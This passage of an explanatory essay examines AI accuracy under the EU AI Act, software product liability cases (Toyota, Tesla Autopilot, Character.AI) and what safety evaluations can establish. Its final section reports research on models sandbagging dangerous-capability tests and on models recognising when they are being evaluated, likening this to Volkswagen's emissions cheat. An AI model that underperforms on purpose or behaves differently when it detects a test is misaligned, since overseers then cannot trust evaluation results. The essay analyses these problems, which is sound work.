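| 92% | 3 | 90% | 90% | Pass |

The same performance fails in one case and passes in the other two. The second provider passes because it allowed itself a larger loss, and the third because it claimed less. The formula could therefore encourage providers to claim less in their documentation, although customers who compare products would push them to claim more. Paul and Nandy accept that the numbers involve judgment. They want providers to declare and justify each one so that an assessor can contest it, instead of leaving it hidden in the code.

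The Act sets no minimum pass mark, and much depends on where that mark is set. Paul and Nandy tested a high-risk advisory chatbot with 200 attacks, 8% of which elicited advice the chatbot was supposed to withhold. They counted this as a failure, but a chatbot that resisted 92% of attacks would have just passed under the pass mark in the first row of the table.

The chatbot also illustrates why Article 15 covers the whole lifecycle. It searched a collection of documents for answers, and its operators rebuilt that collection three times in six weeks. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the rate of hallucinations (made-up answers) rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, though nobody had altered the model, and a test at launch would have missed the increase.

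### The case for and against open wording

EU product law usually states the result a product must achieve and leaves the method to engineers. This approach suits the AI Act because one article has to cover exam grading, credit scoring and medical scans. If the Act required at least 95% accuracy, the inert melanoma program would pass, while a useful system for a difficult task might be banned. The figure would also soon be out of date. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who criticise much of current practice, conclude that uniform metrics or thresholds cannot work across so many uses.

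The objection is that each provider sets its own threshold and, in most cases, also judges whether it has met it. A company under commercial pressure can pick the metric on which its system looks best. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry about superficial compliance, and note that auditors and authorities may lack the access and resources to uncover the choices behind a score. EU guidance on product law says such requirements should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even without standards. The term "appropriate" is probably not that precise.

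Open wording doesn't leave providers entirely free, because an authority or court can disagree about what was appropriate, and the documentation duties give it a record to assess. Those duties could be stronger without setting any threshold. The Act already requires accuracy figures for relevant groups of people but, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe, it doesn't explicitly require separate figures for different kinds of error, so a provider might report one combined score. A rule requiring providers of systems like the melanoma programs to report missed cases and false alarms separately would suit many uses and would immediately expose the inert program.

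Some critics think the Act's requirements are already too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to excessive demands on high-risk systems and calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". Vague wording can make this problem worse, because a cautious company may spend heavily on tests that no authority would have required.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

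Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. At the Commission's request, committees of the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act, draft and approve them. If the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. Unlike the English presumption that computers work, this one applies only if the provider follows the standard.

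Providers may show compliance without following a harmonised standard, but they then have to persuade the authorities that their own method is good enough. Most would probably rather follow the standard, so whoever writes it would largely decide what "accurate" and "robust" mean in practice. The presumption of conformity that comes from following a standard covers only the Act's requirements, and the EU's product liability rules separately govern whether a product is defective.

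The standards may contain few numbers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the one on accuracy to regulate procedure, such as how to select, measure and document metrics, while leaving the hard choices to providers. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* supports this, describing the planned standard as "not specific to any particular sector". If the standard covers only procedure, a provider that carefully documented a poor threshold might still benefit from the presumption of conformity, and the authority would have to show that the threshold was too low.

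*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, favours a small number of general standards. Tamponi and colleagues note that the brief also expects these standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, and doubt that general standards can meet that expectation. They would keep a common core, add standards for particular fields, and maintain a shared collection of test methods that providers could help update. Some narrower work is under way, including a draft on how to evaluate the accuracy of computer-vision systems, which is listed in the Luxembourg government's *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

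Work on the standards is well behind schedule. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. These included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

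| Subject | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; presumption since 14 October |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for comment in May |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | In development |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | In development |

In July, CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard covers how a provider organises its work and checks quality, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or robust.

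The standards bodies planned a single standard for accuracy and robustness but have since split it in two. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, dates the accuracy project from 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. Neither standard looks likely to be ready by the end of the year. The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is further along. Providers may therefore gain a presumption of conformity for cybersecurity before they gain one for accuracy or robustness.

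The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). If the standards end up determining which errors are tolerable, even people who never read them have an interest in who wrote them.

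The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were missing. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of the amendments on 29 June. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

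On 2 August 2026, authorities began enforcing the parts of the Act that already apply. These include the ban on certain AI practices but not Article 15, so the first enforcement cases will concern other duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. A court might have to interpret "appropriate" sooner if a buyer has written Article 15 into a contract, and for now it would do so without a harmonised standard on accuracy or robustness.

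## "Safe" and "defective": software in product liability cases

An AI system can meet every requirement of the AI Act and still injure someone. If that person sues its maker under product liability law, the court has to decide whether the product was defective. Programmers use "defect" to mean a departure from the specification, and safety engineers call a system safe if its risk is below a stated level, such as one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of use. A product that meets both standards can still be legally defective.

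### The legal tests

US product liability is mainly state law and varies by state, but courts generally recognise three kinds of defect: manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked brake disc in one car out of thousands. Every copy of a program contains the same bug, so software cases usually concern the design or the warnings, even though the definition of a manufacturing defect resembles the programmer's definition of a defect.

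Courts judge designs in two main ways. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the injured person usually has to point to a reasonable alternative. In its simplest form, risk-utility is a comparison of costs. If the alternative would add B to the cost of each unit and reduce the probability of an accident by p, and an accident costs L on average, leaving it out is unreasonable when

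B < p × L

Suppose a $2 check would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $5 million accident over a car's life. The expected saving is $50 per car, so a design without the check fails the test, even if the car's risk is already below the engineers' limit. B, the burden of the alternative design, also has to include any usefulness the alternative would sacrifice, and experts often disagree about this.

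A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Negligence is a separate claim, which depends on whether the maker took reasonable care. The table applies these ideas to an imaginary system that keeps a car in its lane.

| The lane-keeping system | In engineering terms | In law |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the wrong date on the dashboard | Defective, because it departs from the specification | Not defective, because nobody is less safe |
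| Steers as specified on roads with junctions, but can't detect crossing traffic | No departure from the specification | Possible design defect |
| Fails dangerously once in 200 million hours, though a $2 check would prevent most failures | Safe, if the limit is one in 100 million | Possible design defect under risk-utility |
| Works well on motorways, but the manual buries the advice to use it only there | Meets the specification | Possible failure to warn |

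Midpage's case summary *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* notes that Georgia weighs a product's risk against its utility. Oklahoma and Florida rely mainly on consumer expectations. Advertising tends to matter more in those two states because it shapes what consumers expect.

### Toyota and the NASA study

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, a valve that lets air into the engine and so controls its power. In Toyota's electronic system, sensors measure the pedal's position, software calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor moves it. During the 2000s, drivers reported that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves. The company recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick, but many owners suspected the software.

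In 2010 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA engineers whether the electronics in Toyota cars could open the throttle wide without the driver's input. The engineers studied the source code and hardware and tested cars that had prompted complaints. They found some weaknesses, including tin whiskers (hair-thin growths of metal that can cause short circuits) in some pedal sensors, but no electronic fault that explained the large throttle openings drivers had described. In their 2011 report they did not clear the system, because nobody could prove by analysis and testing that something so complex had no such fault. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, nevertheless announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

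NASA had also relied on information that was later disputed. Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (the programs inside machines such as cars), first read the NASA report as an outsider. According to *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), lawyers suing Toyota hired him about half a year later. He and other engineers spent about 18 months studying Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland.

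Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* (2013), list several things that NASA did not know. NASA had been told that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, which Barr said was untrue of the 2005 Camry. It had also been told that the program used at most 41% of a memory area called the stack, but Barr calculated 94%, not counting functions that call themselves. NASA also had not received the code for the second chip, which was supposed to detect the main processor's errors.

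### What the experts said about the throttle

Barr testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a 2007 crash in a 2005 Camry that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. He said the Camry's software had 24 tasks, small programs that should all keep running. One, which he called Task X, calculated the throttle opening. If a single bit in the wrong part of memory flipped from 0 to 1 or back, a task could die without the rest of the software stopping.

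If Task X died, the task that moved the throttle would keep following the last command it had received, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect. Toyota had built in fail-safes, but Barr said that five of them were part of Task X and would die with it. A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when its software stops checking in, could not detect the death of most tasks. The second chip could cut the power, but only after the driver changed the pressure on the brake. A driver who was already braking when the task died would have to release the brake completely, which few people would do in a runaway car.

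Other experts for the plaintiffs tested this by deliberately killing tasks in real Camrys. In one test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph went past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Barr said the second chip could have restarted the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle stayed open, at a cost per car of "$0.00". If that was right, B in the risk-utility formula was close to zero, and even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the change.

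Philip Koopman, an expert in safety-critical software at Carnegie Mellon University, testified about Toyota's design and development process. His main concern was single points of failure, which are parts whose failure alone is enough to cause an accident. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a vehicle safety consultancy, both he and Barr concluded that the system was defective and dangerous.

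Some of the evidence was weaker than it sounds. Barr counted over 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, a set of coding rules for the motor industry, and cited NASA's count of more than 11,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. These figures suggest that the code contains more bugs, but like the average of six errors per thousand lines in the TrueAllele case, they don't identify one that could hurt anybody. A Toyota engineer had similarly said in his deposition that all software has bugs and that the issue is whether a bug is important. The staged failures were better evidence on that issue because they showed what would happen if Task X died, although they did not show that it had died in Bookout's car.

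### Causation without a reproduced failure

A federal judge in California had considered this gap a few weeks earlier. Ida St. John, who was 83, had stopped her 2005 Camry outside a school in Georgia in April 2009. She testified that the car accelerated when she took her foot off the brake, and that pressing the brake again had no effect. The car crossed the school yard and hit a brick column. Toyota argued that she might have pressed the wrong pedal, and that none of her experts could trace the crash to a particular defect.

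Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, accepted that "no single expert provides a self-sufficient opinion" linking an identified defect to the crash. He held that this did not defeat the plaintiff's case, because several experts can each supply part of an argument and the law did not require her to name a specific defect. A jury could infer one from a malfunction, particularly as the car could not record its own software failures. He was stricter about faults that an expert could have tested. Midpage reports that he excluded testimony about a suspected "full-throttle bug" because nobody had run the available test. He also excluded several experts' opinions on the ultimate cause, and sent the design and warning claims to trial.

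Failing to reproduce a rare fault is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose the throttle software fails once in 10 million hours of driving. A million cars that each run for an hour a day would have about 36 failures a year. A laboratory that ran ten cars day and night for a year would have less than a 1% chance of seeing one.

That explains why laboratory tests could miss a real fault, but Bookout's lawyers had to show that such a fault probably caused her crash. Barr argued mainly by elimination. Inspections had found no mechanical problem, photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and a witness described the driver as alert and braking. Another expert calculated that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance with the throttle closed. Barr conceded that he could not identify the software defect with complete certainty, partly because restarting the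 car erased the evidence, but he considered the death of Task X more likely than not.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this evidence must be. Suppose that, among crashes blamed on sudden acceleration, drivers pressing the wrong pedal caused twenty for every one that software caused, and that signs of braking as good as those in Bookout's case appear in 60% of the software crashes and 2% of the pedal mistakes. The evidence is then 30 times as probable if the software failed as if the driver pressed the wrong pedal. The odds of a software fault become 30 to 20, a probability of 60%. That is enough for a civil verdict against Toyota, with a 40% chance that the verdict is wrong. If the same signs appeared in 4% of pedal mistakes, the probability of a software fault would be about 43%, and Toyota should win.

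The weak point is therefore how often drivers who press the wrong pedal leave evidence of braking. Their own accounts may not help much, because they sincerely believe they were braking. The stopping distance is better evidence, if the calculation was sound. Eliminating causes also works only if the list of possible causes is complete. An unknown electrical fault would have left the same traces as the death of Task X. Toyota might still have been liable, though, since that fault would also have been in its car.

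Safety engineers disagreed about the case. On one of their mailing lists, a member suggested that the complaints resembled a scare spread by publicity and perhaps had no technical cause. Ladkin (2013), in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, replied that most of the reports came from about 2009 onwards, after Bookout's crash. This timing answers the worry that publicity influenced her account, but it doesn't show what happened in the car.

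Yoshida's *Toyota Case* (2013) reports that this was the first jury to hear extensive evidence about Toyota's source code. On 24 October 2013, the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed it to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before the jury could do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013) reports that the deal was done before sunrise the next day. Because of the settlement, no appeal court reviewed the reasoning on causation.

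Toyota had won a trial in California earlier that month, and it later settled most of the remaining injury claims. It had already settled claims about the lost value of its cars for about $1.6 billion (Insurance Journal, 2013). In March 2014 it agreed to pay another $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal fraud charge (Safety Research & Strategies, *Unfortunate Chapter Continues*). That charge concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals, so resolving it was not an admission about the software.

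### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car had kept a detailed log, but the experts disagreed about what the driver would have done if the design had been different. George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee had pressed the accelerator, raising his speed from 45 mph, Autopilot's limit on that road, to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent to find it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

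Beth Bloom, the federal judge in southern Florida who handled the case, reviewed the evidence before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the SUV and a pedestrian but had not sounded an alarm or braked. The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, concentrated on two design choices that had let McGee rely on Autopilot, and did not say that the automatic emergency brake should have worked.

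Moore's first criticism was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual said that its steering function was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane rural road where McGee crashed. In 2019, at least two other carmakers already restricted their systems to suitable roads. Bloom allowed this opinion because Moore had shown that Tesla knew the limits and could have enforced them.

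He also argued that Tesla did too little about inattentive drivers. After repeated warnings, the car locked a driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He would often pull over, put the car in park and back into drive, and resume Autopilot, on average within two and a half minutes. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Moore said a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash.

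Tesla objected that a longer suspension would have changed the timing of McGee's earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Bloom found this persuasive but left the question to the jury. In her view, either the threat of suspension would have made McGee more attentive, or he would have kept misusing Autopilot and probably lost access to it. Bloom's argument omits a third possibility, which Moore conceded, that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Moore had also supported his opinion with an "empirical study" that consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that this was hardly an empirical study, but held that an engineer could rely on experience. She added that Tesla had since introduced a similar suspension.

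Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, believed that McGee had been complacent and confused about what Autopilot could do. She admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That is a small share, but it amounts to many people when the car is popular, and bystanders cannot choose which drivers they encounter. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

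Tesla's best defence was McGee's own testimony. He accepted that he was responsible for watching the road and stopping at signs. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. But he also testified that he had expected the car to avoid a collision. Stempel (2025) reports that Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, and that she allowed the warning claim to proceed partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on a touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

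In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Rane reads the verdict as a rejection of Tesla's attempt to blame the driver, McGee, though the jury assigned the driver most of the responsibility. McGee had settled separately, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

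Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that it lacked reliable expert evidence and that the design theories failed as a matter of law. It also objected that jurors had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, Electrek (2026) reported. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged the appeal court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has filed a brief for Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

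### Crashes per mile

Tesla published a Vehicle Safety Report on its website that purported to show its cars were far safer with Autopilot than without it. Bloom's order mentions the report alongside the company's other public statements, such as Musk's 2016 claim that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. A carmaker can offer statistics like these as evidence that a system's benefits outweigh its risks, and an injured person can use them to explain why drivers trusted the system too much.

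The value of per-mile crash rates depends on where people drove the miles. Motorways have no junctions or pedestrians and separate opposing traffic, so they tend to have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. If drivers use an assistance system mostly on motorways, its crash rate will look good whatever the system does. The rates below are invented.

| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles on motorways | 0.6 | 0.5 |
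| Crashes per million miles on other roads | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Share of miles on motorways | 95% | 25% |
| Crashes per million miles on all roads | 0.69 | 1.63 |

Cars using the system crash 20% more often on both kinds of road, but the bottom row makes them look more than twice as safe. A fair comparison has to match the roads and preferably also the drivers, the weather and the age of the cars. It would still measure the system and its human supervisor together, because drivers prevent some of the crashes the system would have caused.

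Moore's criticism would have held even if the average had been fair. His alternative was an Autopilot that worked only on the roads Tesla had designed it for, which would have kept any safety benefit on motorways.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

A car is clearly a product, but it is less clear whether software on its own is one. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, so the publisher of a book or game is not strictly liable for what a reader or player does. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that the few courts to consider software had mostly said it was not a product unless it was part of a physical one.

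*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a chatbot app is a product under liability law. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app and killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

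Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included failing to check users' ages, giving them no way to exclude indecent content, and programming the characters to use human mannerisms. Conway drew on an earlier Florida ruling that pedestrians and other road users could sue over the Lyft app because the alleged fault was in the app itself, not in any idea it expressed.

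Design and expression are difficult to separate in a language model. An age check is plainly design. A character's habit of stammering or claiming to be human comes from how the company built and trained the system, but users encounter it only as words. One workable approach would be to treat a general tendency as design and a single reply as expression. Even then, the harm reaches the user through particular replies, and Conway accepted that the alleged defects had made those replies possible.

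She was also "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Because the defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before trial, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her order did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Sewell's death. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide the case. Other families have made similar claims, including in *Raine v. OpenAI*, and courts elsewhere are free to disagree with Conway.

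### Industry standards and company policies

Toyota's coding rules and Tesla's warnings both raised the question of what a careful company would have done. Judges often consider what other companies do, but don't treat it as decisive. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for having no working radio receiver, although such receivers were not yet common on tugs. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI standards, such as NIST's risk management framework, already carry legal force, because courts can ask what was reasonable instead of what was usual.

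In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported US decisions. They found that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that breaking one is rarely enough to establish liability. Standards mostly serve as evidence of narrower points, for example that a safer design was feasible or that people in the industry knew of a danger at the time. A standard written after the accident is much less useful for either purpose.

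In *St. John*, a case against Toyota, Selna let the jury hear some evidence about coding practices because it was relevant to weighing the design's risks and benefits, but breaking a coding rule did not make the car defective. In *Benavides*, Tesla relied on guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers that drivers of cars with driver assistance decide when to use it. The plaintiffs pointed to competitors' restrictions on similar systems and to a recommendation from US crash investigators that carmakers limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for. The Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The tugboat case suggests that such a duty can exist, but the Chamber has a point that a company can't be expected to copy every precaution its rivals take.

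A company's own safety policy can be used as evidence in similar ways. If an AI developer's policy requires a test before release and the developer skips it, the policy shows that the developer knew of the risk and considered the test practical. Barr used Toyota's internal coding rules this way and said the company had broken at least 32% of them. But if courts treated every internal rule as the legal minimum, companies that set ambitious rules would face more liability than those that wrote none. Courts therefore usually let juries consider a policy without making it the standard of care.

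Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially wary of AI standards, because committees are writing them before there is much experience of accidents. A developer that follows such a standard will have useful evidence for its expert to explain, though probably not a complete defence.

### The EU directive

From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability settles some of these questions by statute. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes in a device or over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so European courts may have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, much as Conway did.

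A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but the standard is what the public may expect, not what the particular user expected. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and how any ability it has to keep learning affects its safety. A maker can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it came from a software update under the maker's control, or from the lack of one needed for safety.

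Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which was the hard part for St. John and Bookout. The directive makes this easier in two ways. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Courts must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

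| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose |
| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
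| A defect, causation or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the fact is likely |

The last row could matter most for AI. A driver in Bookout's position could argue that nobody can reconstruct what the software did, and that the signs of braking and the lack of a mechanical cause make a defect likely. The company would then have to prove otherwise. How much this helps the driver will depend largely on whether judges read "likely" as requiring less than their ordinary standard of proof. In several EU countries, that standard is much stricter than the American one, which requires a plaintiff to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

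The presumption that a product is defective if it breaches safety requirements connects the directive to the AI Act. Once Article 15 applies, a person injured by a high-risk system that lacked appropriate robustness could use that failure to have the court presume a defect, if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The directive does not presume that a system which complies with the Act is free of defects.

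One defence lets a maker escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Countries can exclude this defence in their own law, but where it applies, an AI developer might try it for a behaviour that no test available at the time could have revealed. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a person's purely financial losses. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with fault-based claims, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

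The new rules cover only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. For older products, courts will still apply the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

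## "Tested" and "evaluated": what safety tests can establish and how litigants use them

A maker that argues nobody could have discovered a defect has to show which tests were possible at the time, and a court will want to know which ones the maker ran. AI developers call their tests evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester chooses a set of tasks or prompts, fixes the conditions (the model version, its instructions and tools, and the number of attempts) and applies a scoring rule to the results. Developers usually publish the scores in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model.

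Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Others measure propensity, such as how often it gives dangerous advice. A model that breaks into a test network once has the capability, even if it failed a hundred times before. Measuring propensity takes many more trials, because a single instance of dangerous advice shows that it can happen but not how often. A company that says it "tested" a model for dangerous advice has disclosed only that someone ran a test, not how many trials it included or what it found.

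### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer puts a chatbot through n trials and finds no harmful reply. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three.

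| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A chatbot with 3,000 clean trials might never fail, so a lawyer who told a jury that it had probably harmed 10,000 people would be misusing the table. A company that advertised "3,000 tests without a single failure" would be encouraging people to make the opposite mistake and assume that the chatbot never fails.

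The rule also assumes that the 3,000 trials are independent. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, and all the versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the test is only as strong as about 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3%.

An opposing expert should also ask how many runs came before the published one. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate versions of a model, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 trials. Each version has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one does so by luck is about 64%. If the developer releases that version and publishes only its result, the 3/n bound will be wrong even if every number in the system card is true.

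Comparisons between models raise a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares new models with older ones, including GPT-4o, which had powered ChatGPT. The faster GPT-5 model scored lower than GPT-4o in several categories of forbidden content. OpenAI attributed three of these declines, including one for sexual content involving minors, to "natural noise" because they were not statistically significant. That may be right, but a small test can easily miss a real decline. If each model answered 200 prompts, a fall in the share of safe answers from 90% to 85% would not be significant, although failures would have increased by half.

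### From single replies to long conversations

Many safety tests score one reply at a time, but people often talk to chatbots for hours. If each reply independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all 100 replies in a conversation are safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Real replies are not independent. If failures cluster in a few conversations that go wrong from the start, 99% of conversations could be clean. If they are spread so evenly that every 100-turn conversation contains exactly one, none would be clean. Both patterns produce the same 99% score per reply, so a reader can infer very little from that score alone about long conversations, which have to be tested directly.

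Heavy users are the most likely to encounter a failure. If a chatbot fails once in 10,000 replies, a user who gets 300 replies a day has about a 59% chance of at least one failure over 30 days. This overstates the danger for most people, because replies about homework carry almost no risk, but someone who spends those hours discussing despair may face a higher failure rate than the average.

### Problems that more trials don't solve

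A test can have a huge sample and still not measure what its name suggests. OpenAI used an AI grader to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and people who checked the grader's work agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader had often caught errors the people missed. That is plausible, but an outsider can't tell from the score whether it is true.

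The choice of topics to test matters at least as much as the choice of grader. In its August 2025 system card, OpenAI described emotional dependency and mental distress as concerns it was still learning to measure. By October it had tests for both, and it ran them on the August model and the new one. OpenAI reported that the August model passed 27.3% of the mental health test and 50.7% of the emotional reliance test, while the October model passed 92.6% and 97.6%. OpenAI had therefore released the August model with a weakness that no published score could have revealed, because the tests for it did not yet exist.

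Capability tests can also miss things a model can do. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Better instructions or tools may raise the rate further. Models can also hide their abilities. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that leading models of the time could, when instructed, do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while answering ordinary questions normally. One sensible response is to take precautions in case the model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its more powerful GPT-5 model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its safeguards for that level of risk.

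Models increasingly recognise tests, which may be the hardest problem of all. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions while the test lasted. Engineers had written that software on purpose. Nobody has to program an AI model to treat tests differently, since it may pick up the habit in training. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, covers the institute's tests of models before release. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.)

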